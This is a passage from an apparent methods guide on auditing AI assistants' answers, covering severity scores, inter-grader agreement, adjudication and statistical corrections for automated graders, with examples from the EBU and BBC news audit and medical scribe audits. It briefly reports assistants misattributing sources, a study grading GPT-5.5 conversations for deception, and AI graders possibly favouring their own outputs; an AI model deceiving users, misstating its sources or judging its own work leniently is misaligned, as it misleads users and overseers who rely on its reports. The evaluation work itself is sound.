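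Under these ratings, 45% of answers had a significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. The share with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance alone would rarely produce such a spread. The EBU and BBC suggest that differences in language, source availability and how journalists applied the scale may all have contributed.

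Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. But the counts in the report's appendix give a different order for each criterion:

| Answers with significant issues | Gemini | Perplexity | Copilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy | 13.9% | 16.3% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| Sourcing | 71.6% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 23.6% |
| Context | 12.6% | 9.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| Any criterion | 76% | 30% | 37% | 36% |

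Gemini had the lowest rate of significant issues with general accuracy (94 of 675 answers), and ChatGPT had the highest (135 of 678). The difference is about three standard errors if the answers are independent, but they are not quite, because every broadcaster used the same 30 questions. The evidence is therefore weaker than three standard errors would suggest. Copilot did worst on context. Sweden's SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers.

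The main text of the report does not show Gemini's lead on accuracy because it combines general accuracy with the accuracy of direct quotes. On this combined measure, all four assistants had significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini lost its lead because it had significant issues with quotes in 59 of the 290 answers that included them.

Gemini's sourcing had two main problems. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check. For example, one answer to Canada's CBC named CBC News as its source but linked to five other sites. The broadcasters had begun their questions with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by naming those sources without using them. Few ordinary users would add such an instruction, so the 76% may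 overstate how often Gemini would have had a significant issue in normal use. A user who wanted to check its answers would still have had good reason to choose another assistant.

The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives the overall figure as "45% of the time". That figure includes accurate answers that lack links, even though these don't misrepresent the news. Most readers would probably take 45% to be the share of answers with accuracy problems, which was actually 20%.

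### One score or several

An auditor who has graded answers by severity may want to combine the levels into one score. The usual way is to count a serious fault as 1 and a minor fault as some fraction *w*, then divide the total by the number of answers:

score = share with a serious fault + *w* × share with only a minor fault

The choice of *w* can decide which system comes out best. Applying the formula to the general accuracy ratings, with "significant" as serious and "some" as minor, gives these scores, where lower is better:

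| Weight of a minor fault (*w*) | Gemini | Perplexity | Copilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 18.4 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| 1 | 50.1 | 45.7 | 45.3 | 51.5 |

Gemini has the best score if the weight *w* is below about 0.35, Perplexity if it is between 0.35 and 0.86, and Copilot if it is higher. Some of these leads are small enough to be chance. But Gemini falls from first place to third as *w* increases, and the auditor could not determine the right weight by collecting more data.

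A composite is also hard to interpret because it isn't the share of answers with any particular problem. A system would get the same 32.0 as Gemini if it had serious faults in 32% of its answers and no minor ones, or minor faults in 64% and no serious ones. Most people would much rather use the one with only minor faults.

Changes between model versions can also disappear in an overall score. On HealthBench, which grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria specific to each one, GPT-5.2 scored 63.3% overall and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 62.6%. On the HealthBench Consensus variant, the score rose from 94.5% to 96.6%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 was more precise when it had enough information, but worse at asking for possibly missing information. That difference might matter a great deal to a user with an unusual condition, who could not have inferred it from a 0.7-point fall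 in the overall score.

It is usually better to publish a rate for each level of severity than a single composite rate. This means reporting both the share of answers with a serious fault and the share with any fault. Readers can combine these using whatever weights they like, but they can't recover the separate rates from a composite.

A chart in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives three measures for each model. Between OpenAI's o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, and the share of responses with at least one major wrong claim fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. The number of correct claims per response fell only slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2. So the newer model did not lower its error rates simply by saying much less, though the chart can't show whether it left out the facts that mattered most.

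A single score makes sense when someone has to make one decision and can estimate what the faults cost. Suppose a company pays £50 to correct a serious fault and £5 to correct a minor one. A minor fault then has a weight of 0.1, and the score multiplied by £50 is the expected cost per answer. Using the accuracy ratings above, that cost would be £8.76 for Gemini and £9.62 for Perplexity. The company should set its cost estimates before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a product.

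## When graders disagree

Two careful graders can reach different verdicts on the same answer, as three examples from the EBU and BBC audit of news assistants show. ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the SRF article it cited described the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. A grader who doesn't open the article will pass the answer by mistake. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but surrogacy there is a legal grey area. One grader might call the answer false and another a tolerable simplification. Both could be following the grading standard, the written rule for how much evidence, and how serious a fault, makes an answer count as wrong. The broadcasters also asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. Informed people differ on that, so graders may disagree about a flat "yes" even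 if they read carefully and apply the same rule.

A second reading will catch many slips. If the standard is vague, the auditor has to rewrite it and regrade every answer, because the old verdicts were based on different rules. Neither remedy will make informed people agree about Orbán, so the auditor should report that split. Auditors can find out which problem they have by asking the graders to exchange reasons. A grader who made a slip will usually admit it on seeing the evidence. If both graders accept the same facts but read the rule differently, the standard is vague. If they agree on the facts and the rule but still reach different verdicts, the disagreement is probably real.

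Graders sometimes disagree because the user's question is unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes vague concepts from ambiguous instructions, which give too little context to show what the person wanted. Rewriting the grading standard won't help much when the instructions are ambiguous.

Grading mistakes are hard to avoid because the work is slow. Journalists in the EBU and BBC audit reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

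### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters graders who pass almost everything, since they would agree on most answers without reading them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader flagged answers at random at their own overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

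Fogliato and colleagues had AI models grade 120 conversations with GPT-5.5 for deception. Their published totals imply these verdicts for two of the graders:

| | Opus 4.7 flags | Opus 4.7 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 flags | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 passes | 14 | 84 | 98 |
| Total | 24 | 96 | 120 |

The graders agree on 94 of the 120 conversations, so the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, is 0.783. GPT-5.5 flags 18.3% of the 120 and Opus 4.7 flags 20%. By chance, both would flag 3.7% (0.183 × 0.2) and both would pass 65.3% (0.817 × 0.8), so the expected agreement, *P*ₑ, is 0.69. Kappa is therefore (0.783 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.30. In 84 of the 94 agreements, both graders passed the conversation. Of the 36 conversations that at least one grader flagged, both flagged only 10.

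Kappa also tends to fall when errors are rare, even if the graders are just as good. Suppose two graders each flag 80% of the wrong answers (their detection rate) and 5% of the right ones (their false-flag rate), and make their mistakes independently.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 51% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 89% | 84% | 0.33 |

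When errors are rare, raw agreement goes up and kappa goes down, so a lower kappa doesn't show that the graders of an accurate system are worse than the graders of a poor one. But it does reflect a real problem, which is that their flags are less trustworthy than they would be if half the answers were wrong. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, each grader flags about 88, of which only 40 are wrong.

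The audit of AI medical scribes by Fox and colleagues shows the same pattern. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two AI reviewers from different developers judged 5,898 of these candidates. The reviewers agreed on 86.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.44 because both rejected most of the candidates. If an auditor publishes the full two-by-two table, readers can calculate both the agreement rate and kappa.

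Cohen's kappa compares two graders. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them, even if each grades only some of the answers:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the auditor pooled all the verdicts and paired them at random. For the 120 conversations, *D*ₒ is 26/120, or 0.217. Two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of 46 flags and 194 passes differ 31.1% of the time, so *D*ₑ is 0.311 and alpha is also about 0.30.

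Alpha can also account for severity. On a scale of no fault, minor fault and serious fault, a common version counts a disagreement between no fault and serious fault four times as heavily as one between adjacent grades. Alpha would suit an audit like the EBU and BBC's, which had 271 journalists, but only answers graded by at least two people count towards it.

Neither statistic measures accuracy, since two graders can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

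### Combining the verdicts

An auditor who wants one verdict per answer can take a majority vote. If three graders each have a detection rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5%, and err independently, the majority detects 90% of the wrong answers and flags only 0.7% of the right ones. But voting lowers the detection rate for faults that most graders overlook. If each grader has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, the majority catches it only 35% of the time, because two graders who miss it can outvote the one who noticed it.

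Expert adjudication replaces the vote with a better-qualified judge. Two graders work separately, and their verdict stands if they agree. If they split, an expert sees the answer, the evidence and both graders' reasons, and decides. This saves a lot of expert time because the graders would split on only about 106 answers in the example with 50 wrong answers in 1,000. But the expert never sees an error that both graders missed.

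In the scribe audit, a third AI model decided the 812 candidates on which the two reviewers disagreed, upholding 195 and rejecting 617. Using the full panel instead of one reviewer had little effect on the overall count, however. On a sample of the candidates, the harsher reviewer alone upheld 9.3%, compared with 10.3% for the full panel.

A majority vote treats every grader as equally reliable. The Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each grader's reliability from the pattern of verdicts, without needing to know which verdicts are right. It goes through these steps:

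1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being wrong, such as the share of its graders who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate the overall error rate and each grader's detection rate and false-flag rate.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The estimated error rate is the average of the final probabilities.

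Suppose the model estimates that 10% of answers are wrong, that Ann flags 90% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, and that Bob and Carl each flag 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Ann flags an answer that Bob and Carl pass. The odds that it is wrong start at 0.1/0.9. Ann's flag multiplies them by 0.9/0.02, and each pass from the others multiplies them by 0.5/0.9. This gives odds of 1.54, or a probability of 61%, although a majority vote would have passed the answer. If Bob and Carl flag an answer and Ann passes it, the probability that it is wrong is 22%, although a majority vote would have failed it.

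The model needs at least three graders. Two graders produce four possible patterns of verdicts, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers. That is too few to estimate the model's five unknowns, which are the error rate and two rates for each grader. With three graders, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

It also assumes that graders make their mistakes independently. If two AI graders tend to make the same mistakes, the model will rate them as reliable because they agree, and rate the human who disagrees with them as less reliable. And it assumes that every answer has a true verdict. On a question like the one about Orbán, it would rate an informed minority as bad graders.

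### Checking only the flagged answers

Reviewing flagged errors before publication can remove those flagged by mistake, but it can't find errors that the graders missed. In the EBU and BBC audit, for example, staff checked the serious faults that journalists had flagged.

Rechecking only the flagged answers can move the estimated error rate further from the truth. Suppose 150 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The graders flag 105 of these and miss 45, and they also flag 34 right answers by mistake. The measured error rate is 13.9%, close to the true 15%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. A perfect check of the 139 flagged answers removes the 34 false flags but doesn't find the 45 missed errors, so the measured rate falls to 10.5%.

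The remedy is to check a random sample of the 861 passed answers too. A sample of 200 would contain about 10 of the missed errors, enough to suggest a total of roughly 45.

Fox and colleagues showed clinicians 13 candidate errors that their review panel had rated important but rejected, mixed in with errors it had upheld. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine. The panel had rejected 1,697 such candidates. If even half were genuine, they would outnumber the 618 findings that the audit counted, though some would be duplicates.

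Thirteen is a small sample, and the clinicians may have been too ready to agree. One accepted 29 of the 30 items they reviewed, and the other accepted all 16 of theirs. As Fox and colleagues acknowledge, this could mean that nearly all the errors were real or that clinicians tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. Including some invented errors would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

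In a separate check, a physician reviewed ten omissions that the panel had declined to count, gave a verdict on eight, and judged that the panel was right to reject all eight. This result differs from the earlier one, but the two are compatible because a note can have a real fault that is too minor to count under a strict standard.

### Reporting the disagreement

Adjudication and voting both produce a single verdict, which is misleading if more than one verdict is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such grading tasks indeterminate. They distinguish three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing a grader to choose one option when several seem reasonable.

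When a grader thinks an answer could fairly pass or fail but has to choose one, the auditor can't tell that verdict from a confident one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the lost information can't be recovered from forced choices alone, even if the graders never make a mistake. They propose letting graders select every verdict they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Another solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with this option worked as well for choosing an automated grader as three ratings without it.

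The forced choice can also lead an auditor to pick the wrong automated grader. People and AI models may break ties in different directions, so a model that understands the task well can appear to disagree with people. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing the model that best matched people's forced choices sometimes gave a grader that performed 31% worse than one chosen using response sets.

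GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each flagged about 20% of the 120 conversations above as deceptive, but only 8% were flagged by both, and 30% by at least one. A simple way to report this disagreement is to publish the 8% as clearly deceptive and the other 22% as disputed. This is more informative than either grader's rate. Some of the disputed verdicts will be careless mistakes, so it makes sense to correct those before publishing.

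### More answers or more graders

Grading every answer several times means grading fewer answers. For a simple error rate, that is usually a bad trade. Suppose *N* answers each receive *K* gradings from interchangeable graders, *p* is the share of gradings that are flags, and κ is the kappa between any two graders. If the auditor draws new graders for every answer, the variance of the estimated rate is:

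variance = *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* × (1 + (*K* − 1)κ) / *K*

With a budget of 3,000 gradings, *p* at 9% and κ at 0.4, grading 3,000 answers once each gives a standard error of 0.52 percentage points, while grading 1,000 answers three times each gives 0.70 points. Grading the same answer again helps less than grading a new one because it partly repeats information the auditor already has.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They used ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets to test how reliably an evaluation could tell a model from a slightly worse one. When they scored models against the majority verdict, one or two graders per item worked best on four of the five datasets. When they compared the whole spread of opinion, the best number was between 40 and 240. In *Building better AI benchmarks*,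 a Google post about the work, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using more than ten graders per item if the range of opinion matters, and report that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

Most of these tasks are more subjective than checking a date, and the researchers did not collect new ratings to confirm the simulations. Still, the advice fits an audit well. A sensible compromise is to grade most answers once, which keeps the margin of error small, and a random subset several times to measure how much the graders disagree.

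Using only a few graders creates another problem, because a harsh grader is harsh on every answer. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. In one of their datasets, the same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments. An analysis that ignored the batches suggested that 500 ratings were enough to distinguish two models by accuracy, but accounting for the batches raised the number to 2,500.

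The choice of graders can easily add more error than ordinary sampling does. Suppose graders' flag rates on the same answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and an auditor recruits ten graders at random. The choice of graders alone then contributes a standard error of about 1.6 points (5 / √10), however many answers they grade.

### Blinding and graders with a stake

Blinding means hiding anything that might sway a grader, such as which product wrote the answer, what other graders decided, or whether anyone has already flagged it. The EBU and BBC hid the assistants' names, but a journalist who had graded a few dozen answers could probably still guess which assistant wrote each one. Broadcasters noticed that Copilot tended to give short answers with few links, while ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote longer ones with more headings and bullet points. Auditors can reduce this problem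 by removing the formatting, unless they also want to grade how clearly an answer presents its sources.

Blinding doesn't help if the grader has an interest in the overall result. The journalists worked for broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were using, and many of those broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their content. Their verdicts may still be right, and few people are better qualified to check the news. But the 45% headline rate would be more convincing if graders without that interest had judged a random sample of the same answers.

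Companies that grade their own products have an interest in finding few errors. Fox and colleagues cite several evaluations by vendors of AI scribes and report that none published its full method. In one, 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations contained invented content. The comparison is useful even from a vendor, because a standard that fails a fifth of physicians' notes is probably quite strict. Auditors of chat assistants could make the same comparison by slipping some expert-written answers in among the AI's.

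### How much the grading standard matters

Fox and colleagues tested the effect of the standard directly by having the same AI model review 1,295 of the candidate errors twice, with the same notes, transcripts and settings. For the strict review, they told the model to reject a candidate if it was uncertain or had any defensible reason to reject it. For the lenient review, they told it to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went on file, even if it was minor or arguable.

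The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Under the lenient instruction, 902 candidates went from rejected to upheld, and none went from upheld to rejected. Switching to a reviewer from another developer had a smaller effect. That reviewer upheld 17.8% of the candidates under the strict instruction, but this still nearly doubled the share of notes with an error, from 27.8% to 54.8%.

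The grading instruction mattered more for some kinds of error than for others. The strict panel upheld only 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. Moving such text is nearly always an improvement, but a grader can nearly always defend leaving it where it is. The choice of standard also affected comparisons between products. Under the strict standard, the share of candidate errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the lenient standard, the gap was only 1.2 times, and two of the three scribes swapped places in the ranking.

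The rates of 9.3% and 79.0% measure different things because they come from different grading instructions, so a better method would not find one true rate between them. A hospital may want the strict instruction if it is worried about dangerous mistakes, or the lenient one if it wants tidy records. An auditor has to choose what to measure before grading and print the instruction next to the result.

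Graders can disagree even when they apply the same detailed standard. In the deception study by Fogliato and colleagues, an AI model played the user in six-turn conversations with GPT-5.5, and an automated grader checked each conversation against ten written criteria. A conversation complied if it met every criterion that applied. On the same 120 transcripts, the compliance rate was 80% with Opus 4.7 as the grader, 82% with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Grok 4.3.

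Chance explains little of the disagreement, since five repeat gradings by GPT-5.5 stayed between 81% and 83%. Even the two graders with similar rates differed, with Opus 4.7 more often flagging mild concessions the system made under user pressure and GPT-5.5 more often flagging literal factual errors.

Requiring an answer to pass every criterion can also inflate the error rate. If a grader has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of ten criteria, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag 9.6% of flawless answers. Splitting one criterion into several can therefore make a system look worse when its behaviour hasn't changed.

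The choice of grader also changed which system came out best:

| Grader | Compliance of GPT-5.5 | Compliance of Opus 4.7 | Compliance of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each gave their own conversations the highest compliance rate. This may be favouritism, or each model may behave in line with its own idea of deception. Grok 4.3 passed nearly everything, and the differences in its row are small enough to be due to chance. An auditor who used only one of these graders could publish a confident ranking of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 that another grader would reverse.

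Fogliato and colleagues display this sensitivity with a specification curve, a chart that Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described in 2020. The auditor lists the choices that a reasonable person might have made differently, calculates the rate for every combination of them, and plots the rates from lowest to highest. Marks under each point show which choices produced it. If all the points for one grader sit at the same end, readers can see that the result depends heavily on the choice of grader.

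A full curve can have dozens of points. This shortened version for GPT-5.5 starts from the study's main result of 82% and changes one choice at a time:

| Compliance rate | Grader | Evidence needed to flag | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | **Opus 4.7** | Standard | Grok 4.3 |
| About 80% | GPT-5.5 | **Less** | Grok 4.3 |
| 82% | GPT-5.5 | Standard | Grok 4.3 |
| Above 90% | GPT-5.5 | **More** | Grok 4.3 |
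| Above 90% | GPT-5.5 | Standard | **GPT-5.5** |
| 95% | **Grok 4.3** | Standard | Grok 4.3 |

The range of a specification curve depends on which choices the auditor includes. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't contain the true rate with any stated probability, and grading more conversations wouldn't narrow it much. A company could add implausible alternatives to make a damaging result look uncertain, or leave out an inconvenient grader to make a good result look solid, so it is best to fix the list of choices before grading starts. Fogliato and colleagues also recommend keeping the definition of the fault the same throughout, since otherwise the points on the curve measure different things. They advise against treating a gap between two systems as decisive if it is smaller than the shift caused by changing the grader.

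## Correcting for the errors of an automated grader

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews. At two minutes per claim, a person would need more than 3,000 hours to check them all. Large audits therefore tend to use AI models as graders. These are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes, so a simple count of the answers they flag is usually a biased estimate of the error rate.

Suppose 93 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and an automated grader has a detection rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5%. It flags about 75 wrong answers and 45 right ones. That makes 120 flagged answers, or 12%, when the true error rate is 9.3%. False flags outnumber missed errors because there are nearly ten right answers for every wrong one. The same grader would overstate any true error rate below 20% and understate any above it.

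Grading more answers narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the grader's bias, so the interval still centers on the wrong error rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated audits with 1,000 automated grades. Intervals based on the raw count almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, cancelled out.

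### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An auditor who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can work backwards from the flagged share. Let *p* be the true error rate, *f* the flagged share, *d* the detection rate and *s* the false-flag rate. The flags come from wrong answers that the grader detects and right answers that it flags by mistake:

*f* = *dp* + *s*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

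*p* = (*f* − *s*) / (*d* − *s*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. If a grader flags 12% of all answers, catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones, the estimated error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%.

When errors are rare, the corrected error rate is sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the false-flag rate is really 8%, the corrected error rate is (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.80 − 0.08), or 5.6%. If it is 12%, the corrected error rate is zero, because false flags alone would account for all the flagged answers. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the corrected error rate only from 9.3% to 10.8%.

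Measuring a false-flag rate to within a few points takes a lot of human grading. If people check 100 right answers and find that the grader flagged five, the 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The corrected error rate could then be anywhere from 1% to 13%, even if the auditor knew the detection rate exactly.

The divisor, *d* − *s*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*, measures how well the grader separates wrong answers from right ones. Dividing by it also magnifies any error in the numerator. A divisor of 0.75 makes the error a third larger. If a grader flags 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the divisor is 0.4 and the error becomes 2.5 times as large.

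### Adjusting with a re-check sample

The auditor can correct the total without estimating the grader's error rates. The automated grader judges every answer, people judge a random sample of the same answers, and the auditor uses the average difference between the two sets of verdicts on that sample to adjust the total.

Suppose the automated grader flags 12% of 10,000 answers. People then grade a random 500 of them and judge 54 wrong (10.8%), while the automated grader had flagged 70 of the 500 (14%). The human rate is 3.2 points lower, so the auditor subtracts 3.2 points from 12% and gets 8.8%. This is the difference estimator:

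estimate = automated rate on all answers + (human rate − automated rate on the re-check sample)

Random selection makes the estimate unbiased however bad the grader is. A bad grader only makes the difference noisier, so the auditor needs a larger re-check sample to measure it.

The same sum can be written as 10.8% + (12% − 14%). The grader flagged more of the re-check sample than of the full set, which suggests that the 500 answers happened to include too many wrong ones. The human rate should therefore come down a little. The difference estimator takes off the full two points, but that is too much, since many flags are false. A regression estimator takes off only a fraction, *b*:

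estimate = human rate + *b* × (automated rate on all answers − automated rate on the re-check sample)

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the best *b* is roughly the chance that a flagged answer is wrong minus the chance that a passed answer is wrong. Suppose people judged 44 of the 70 flagged answers wrong (63%) and 10 of the 430 passed answers wrong (2%). Then *b* is about 0.6, and the estimate is 10.8% − 0.6 × 2 percentage points, or 9.6%.

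Setting *b* to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 leaves the human rate unchanged. If the answers the grader flags are no more likely to be wrong than the others, *b* comes out close to 0 and the estimate is roughly what the human grades alone would have given.

AI researchers know these methods as prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) used the difference estimator for averages, and *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the adjustable weight, written λ. Survey statisticians had both methods long before. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formulas match the difference estimator of 1976 and the generalized regression estimator that followed it. US audits of food benefits use the same regression estimator.

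### Which method is more precise

The precision of the regression estimator depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and automated verdicts. With *n* human grades and a very large number of automated ones, its variance is about:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ²) / *n*

This is the variance of the human grades alone, reduced by the share that the automated verdicts can predict. The table gives the standard error of each method when the true error rate is 9.3% and people re-check 500 answers.

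| Method | Grader with 80% detection, 5% false flags | Grader with 50% detection, 10% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Difference | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Regression | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |

Even with the better grader, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a slightly worse estimate of the error rate than the 500 human verdicts alone. The correction uses those verdicts only to estimate the grader's accuracy and ignores their direct evidence about the system's error rate.

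Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the difference estimator is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and that for right-or-wrong verdicts no standard method beats the regression estimator with the best *b*. They also tested the methods on pairs of chatbots, using 414 to 494 human choices between each pair's responses and treating only a tenth of the choices as known. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with regression, 35 to 44 with the difference estimator and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. An interval 96 points wide is almost useless to an auditor. For some pairs, the intervals from the raw count never contained the true figure.

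A grader can agree with people most of the time and still save no human work under the Rogan-Gladen correction. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. The correction needed fewer human grades than checking a random sample by hand for only 6 of the 56 pairs of grader and system on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the correction would have needed four times as many human grades as checking a random sample by hand. GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of the questions right, so a grader that passed every answer would have been nearly as accurate as Sonnet 5.

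If anything, these results overstate how well the Rogan-Gladen estimator performs. Choi and colleagues assumed that the auditor could choose how many right and how many wrong answers people check. An auditor can't do this, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone has graded them.

The difference estimator can also be less accurate than using human labels alone. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that, on one correctness benchmark with 100 human labels, the estimator had about three times the squared error of the human labels alone. This is a good reason to estimate *b* instead of fixing it at 1.

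Estimating *b* adds a little variance. The claim by Angelopoulos and colleagues that their intervals "always improve" on those from human labels alone holds only when the number of labels is large. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) work out the small-sample case in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed scores, the automated grades help only if their correlation with the human ones is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 human grades and 0.04 with 500. Right-or-wrong verdicts aren't normally distributed, but the formula gives a fair idea of the scale. A useless grader would raise the variance by about 5% with 20 human grades and 0.2% with 500, so an audit of any reasonable size risks very little.

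Mani and colleagues also found that intervals tend to be too narrow if the auditor uses the same human grades to choose *b* and to calculate the estimate. Their remedy is to split the re-check sample in half, estimate *b* on each half, apply each value to the other half, and average the two results.

The danger is much greater if the auditor adjusts the grader to fit the re-check sample. In simulations for *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time when a crude prediction rule was fixed in advance. They contained it only about 58% of the time when the rule was fitted to the labelled items, which made up a tenth of all items. An auditor who keeps rewriting the grader's instructions until it agrees with the re-check sample is probably making a similar mistake. It is safer to tune the grader on other answers and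 then leave it unchanged.

### Whether the grader's error rates carry over

Rogan-Gladen's one real advantage is that it still works when a system's error rate changes, as long as the grader's detection and false-flag rates stay the same. An auditor could then measure those rates once and use the grader for months without more human grading.

Suppose the 80% and 5% rates come from March, when 9.3% of answers were wrong, and the true error rate falls to 5% in April. The grader flags 8.75% of April's answers. Rogan-Gladen with March's rates gives exactly 5%, the difference estimator with March's adjustment gives 6.1%, and the regression estimator with March's human grades gives 7.4%. The last two estimates are too high because they rely on how often flagged and passed answers were wrong in March, and a flagged answer is less likely to be wrong when errors are rarer. Lee and colleagues recommend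 Rogan-Gladen for this reason, and it stays unbiased under such a shift in their simulations.

But the grader's error rates can easily change too. If April's version of the assistant writes longer answers, the grader has more chances to flag something wrongly, and its false-flag rate might rise to 8%. It would then flag 11.6% of answers, and correcting with March's rates would give an error rate of 8.8%. The auditor would report almost no improvement, even though the assistant's error rate had nearly halved.

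*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case, in a comparison of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades from one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Mistral Large was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers (*d* − *s* = 0.09) than in Qwen's (0.38). A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models made the wrong result look larger and more certain, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

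With separate human grades for each model, the regression estimator correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. The lower end of its interval was 5.9 points, just above the true lead. No method does well when the grader barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Fiedler also shows that the regression estimator cannot avoid this problem. If an auditor uses human grades from another system, the estimate stays unbiased only if *b* equals 1 / (*d* − *s*), which turns the formula into Rogan-Gladen. For the 80% and 5% grader, *b* would be 1.33 instead of 0.6. For a poor grader, it would be very large when it should be close to zero.

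It is worth checking first whether the grader treats both systems alike, but passing the check doesn't prove much. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in Mistral Large's *d* − *s* between the two models, which were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Drawing a new random re-check sample for each system and each period is much safer, because the auditor then doesn't have to assume that anything carries over.

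| | Rogan-Gladen | Difference and regression |
|---|---|---|
| What must match between the re-checked answers and the full set | The grader's detection and false-flag rates | The relationship between human and automated verdicts, which random selection secures |
| If only the system's error rate changes | Old human grades still work | Old human grades give a biased estimate |
| If the grader's error rates change | Old human grades give a biased estimate | Old human grades give a biased estimate |
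| With a poor grader | Very wide intervals | Regression falls back on the human grades |

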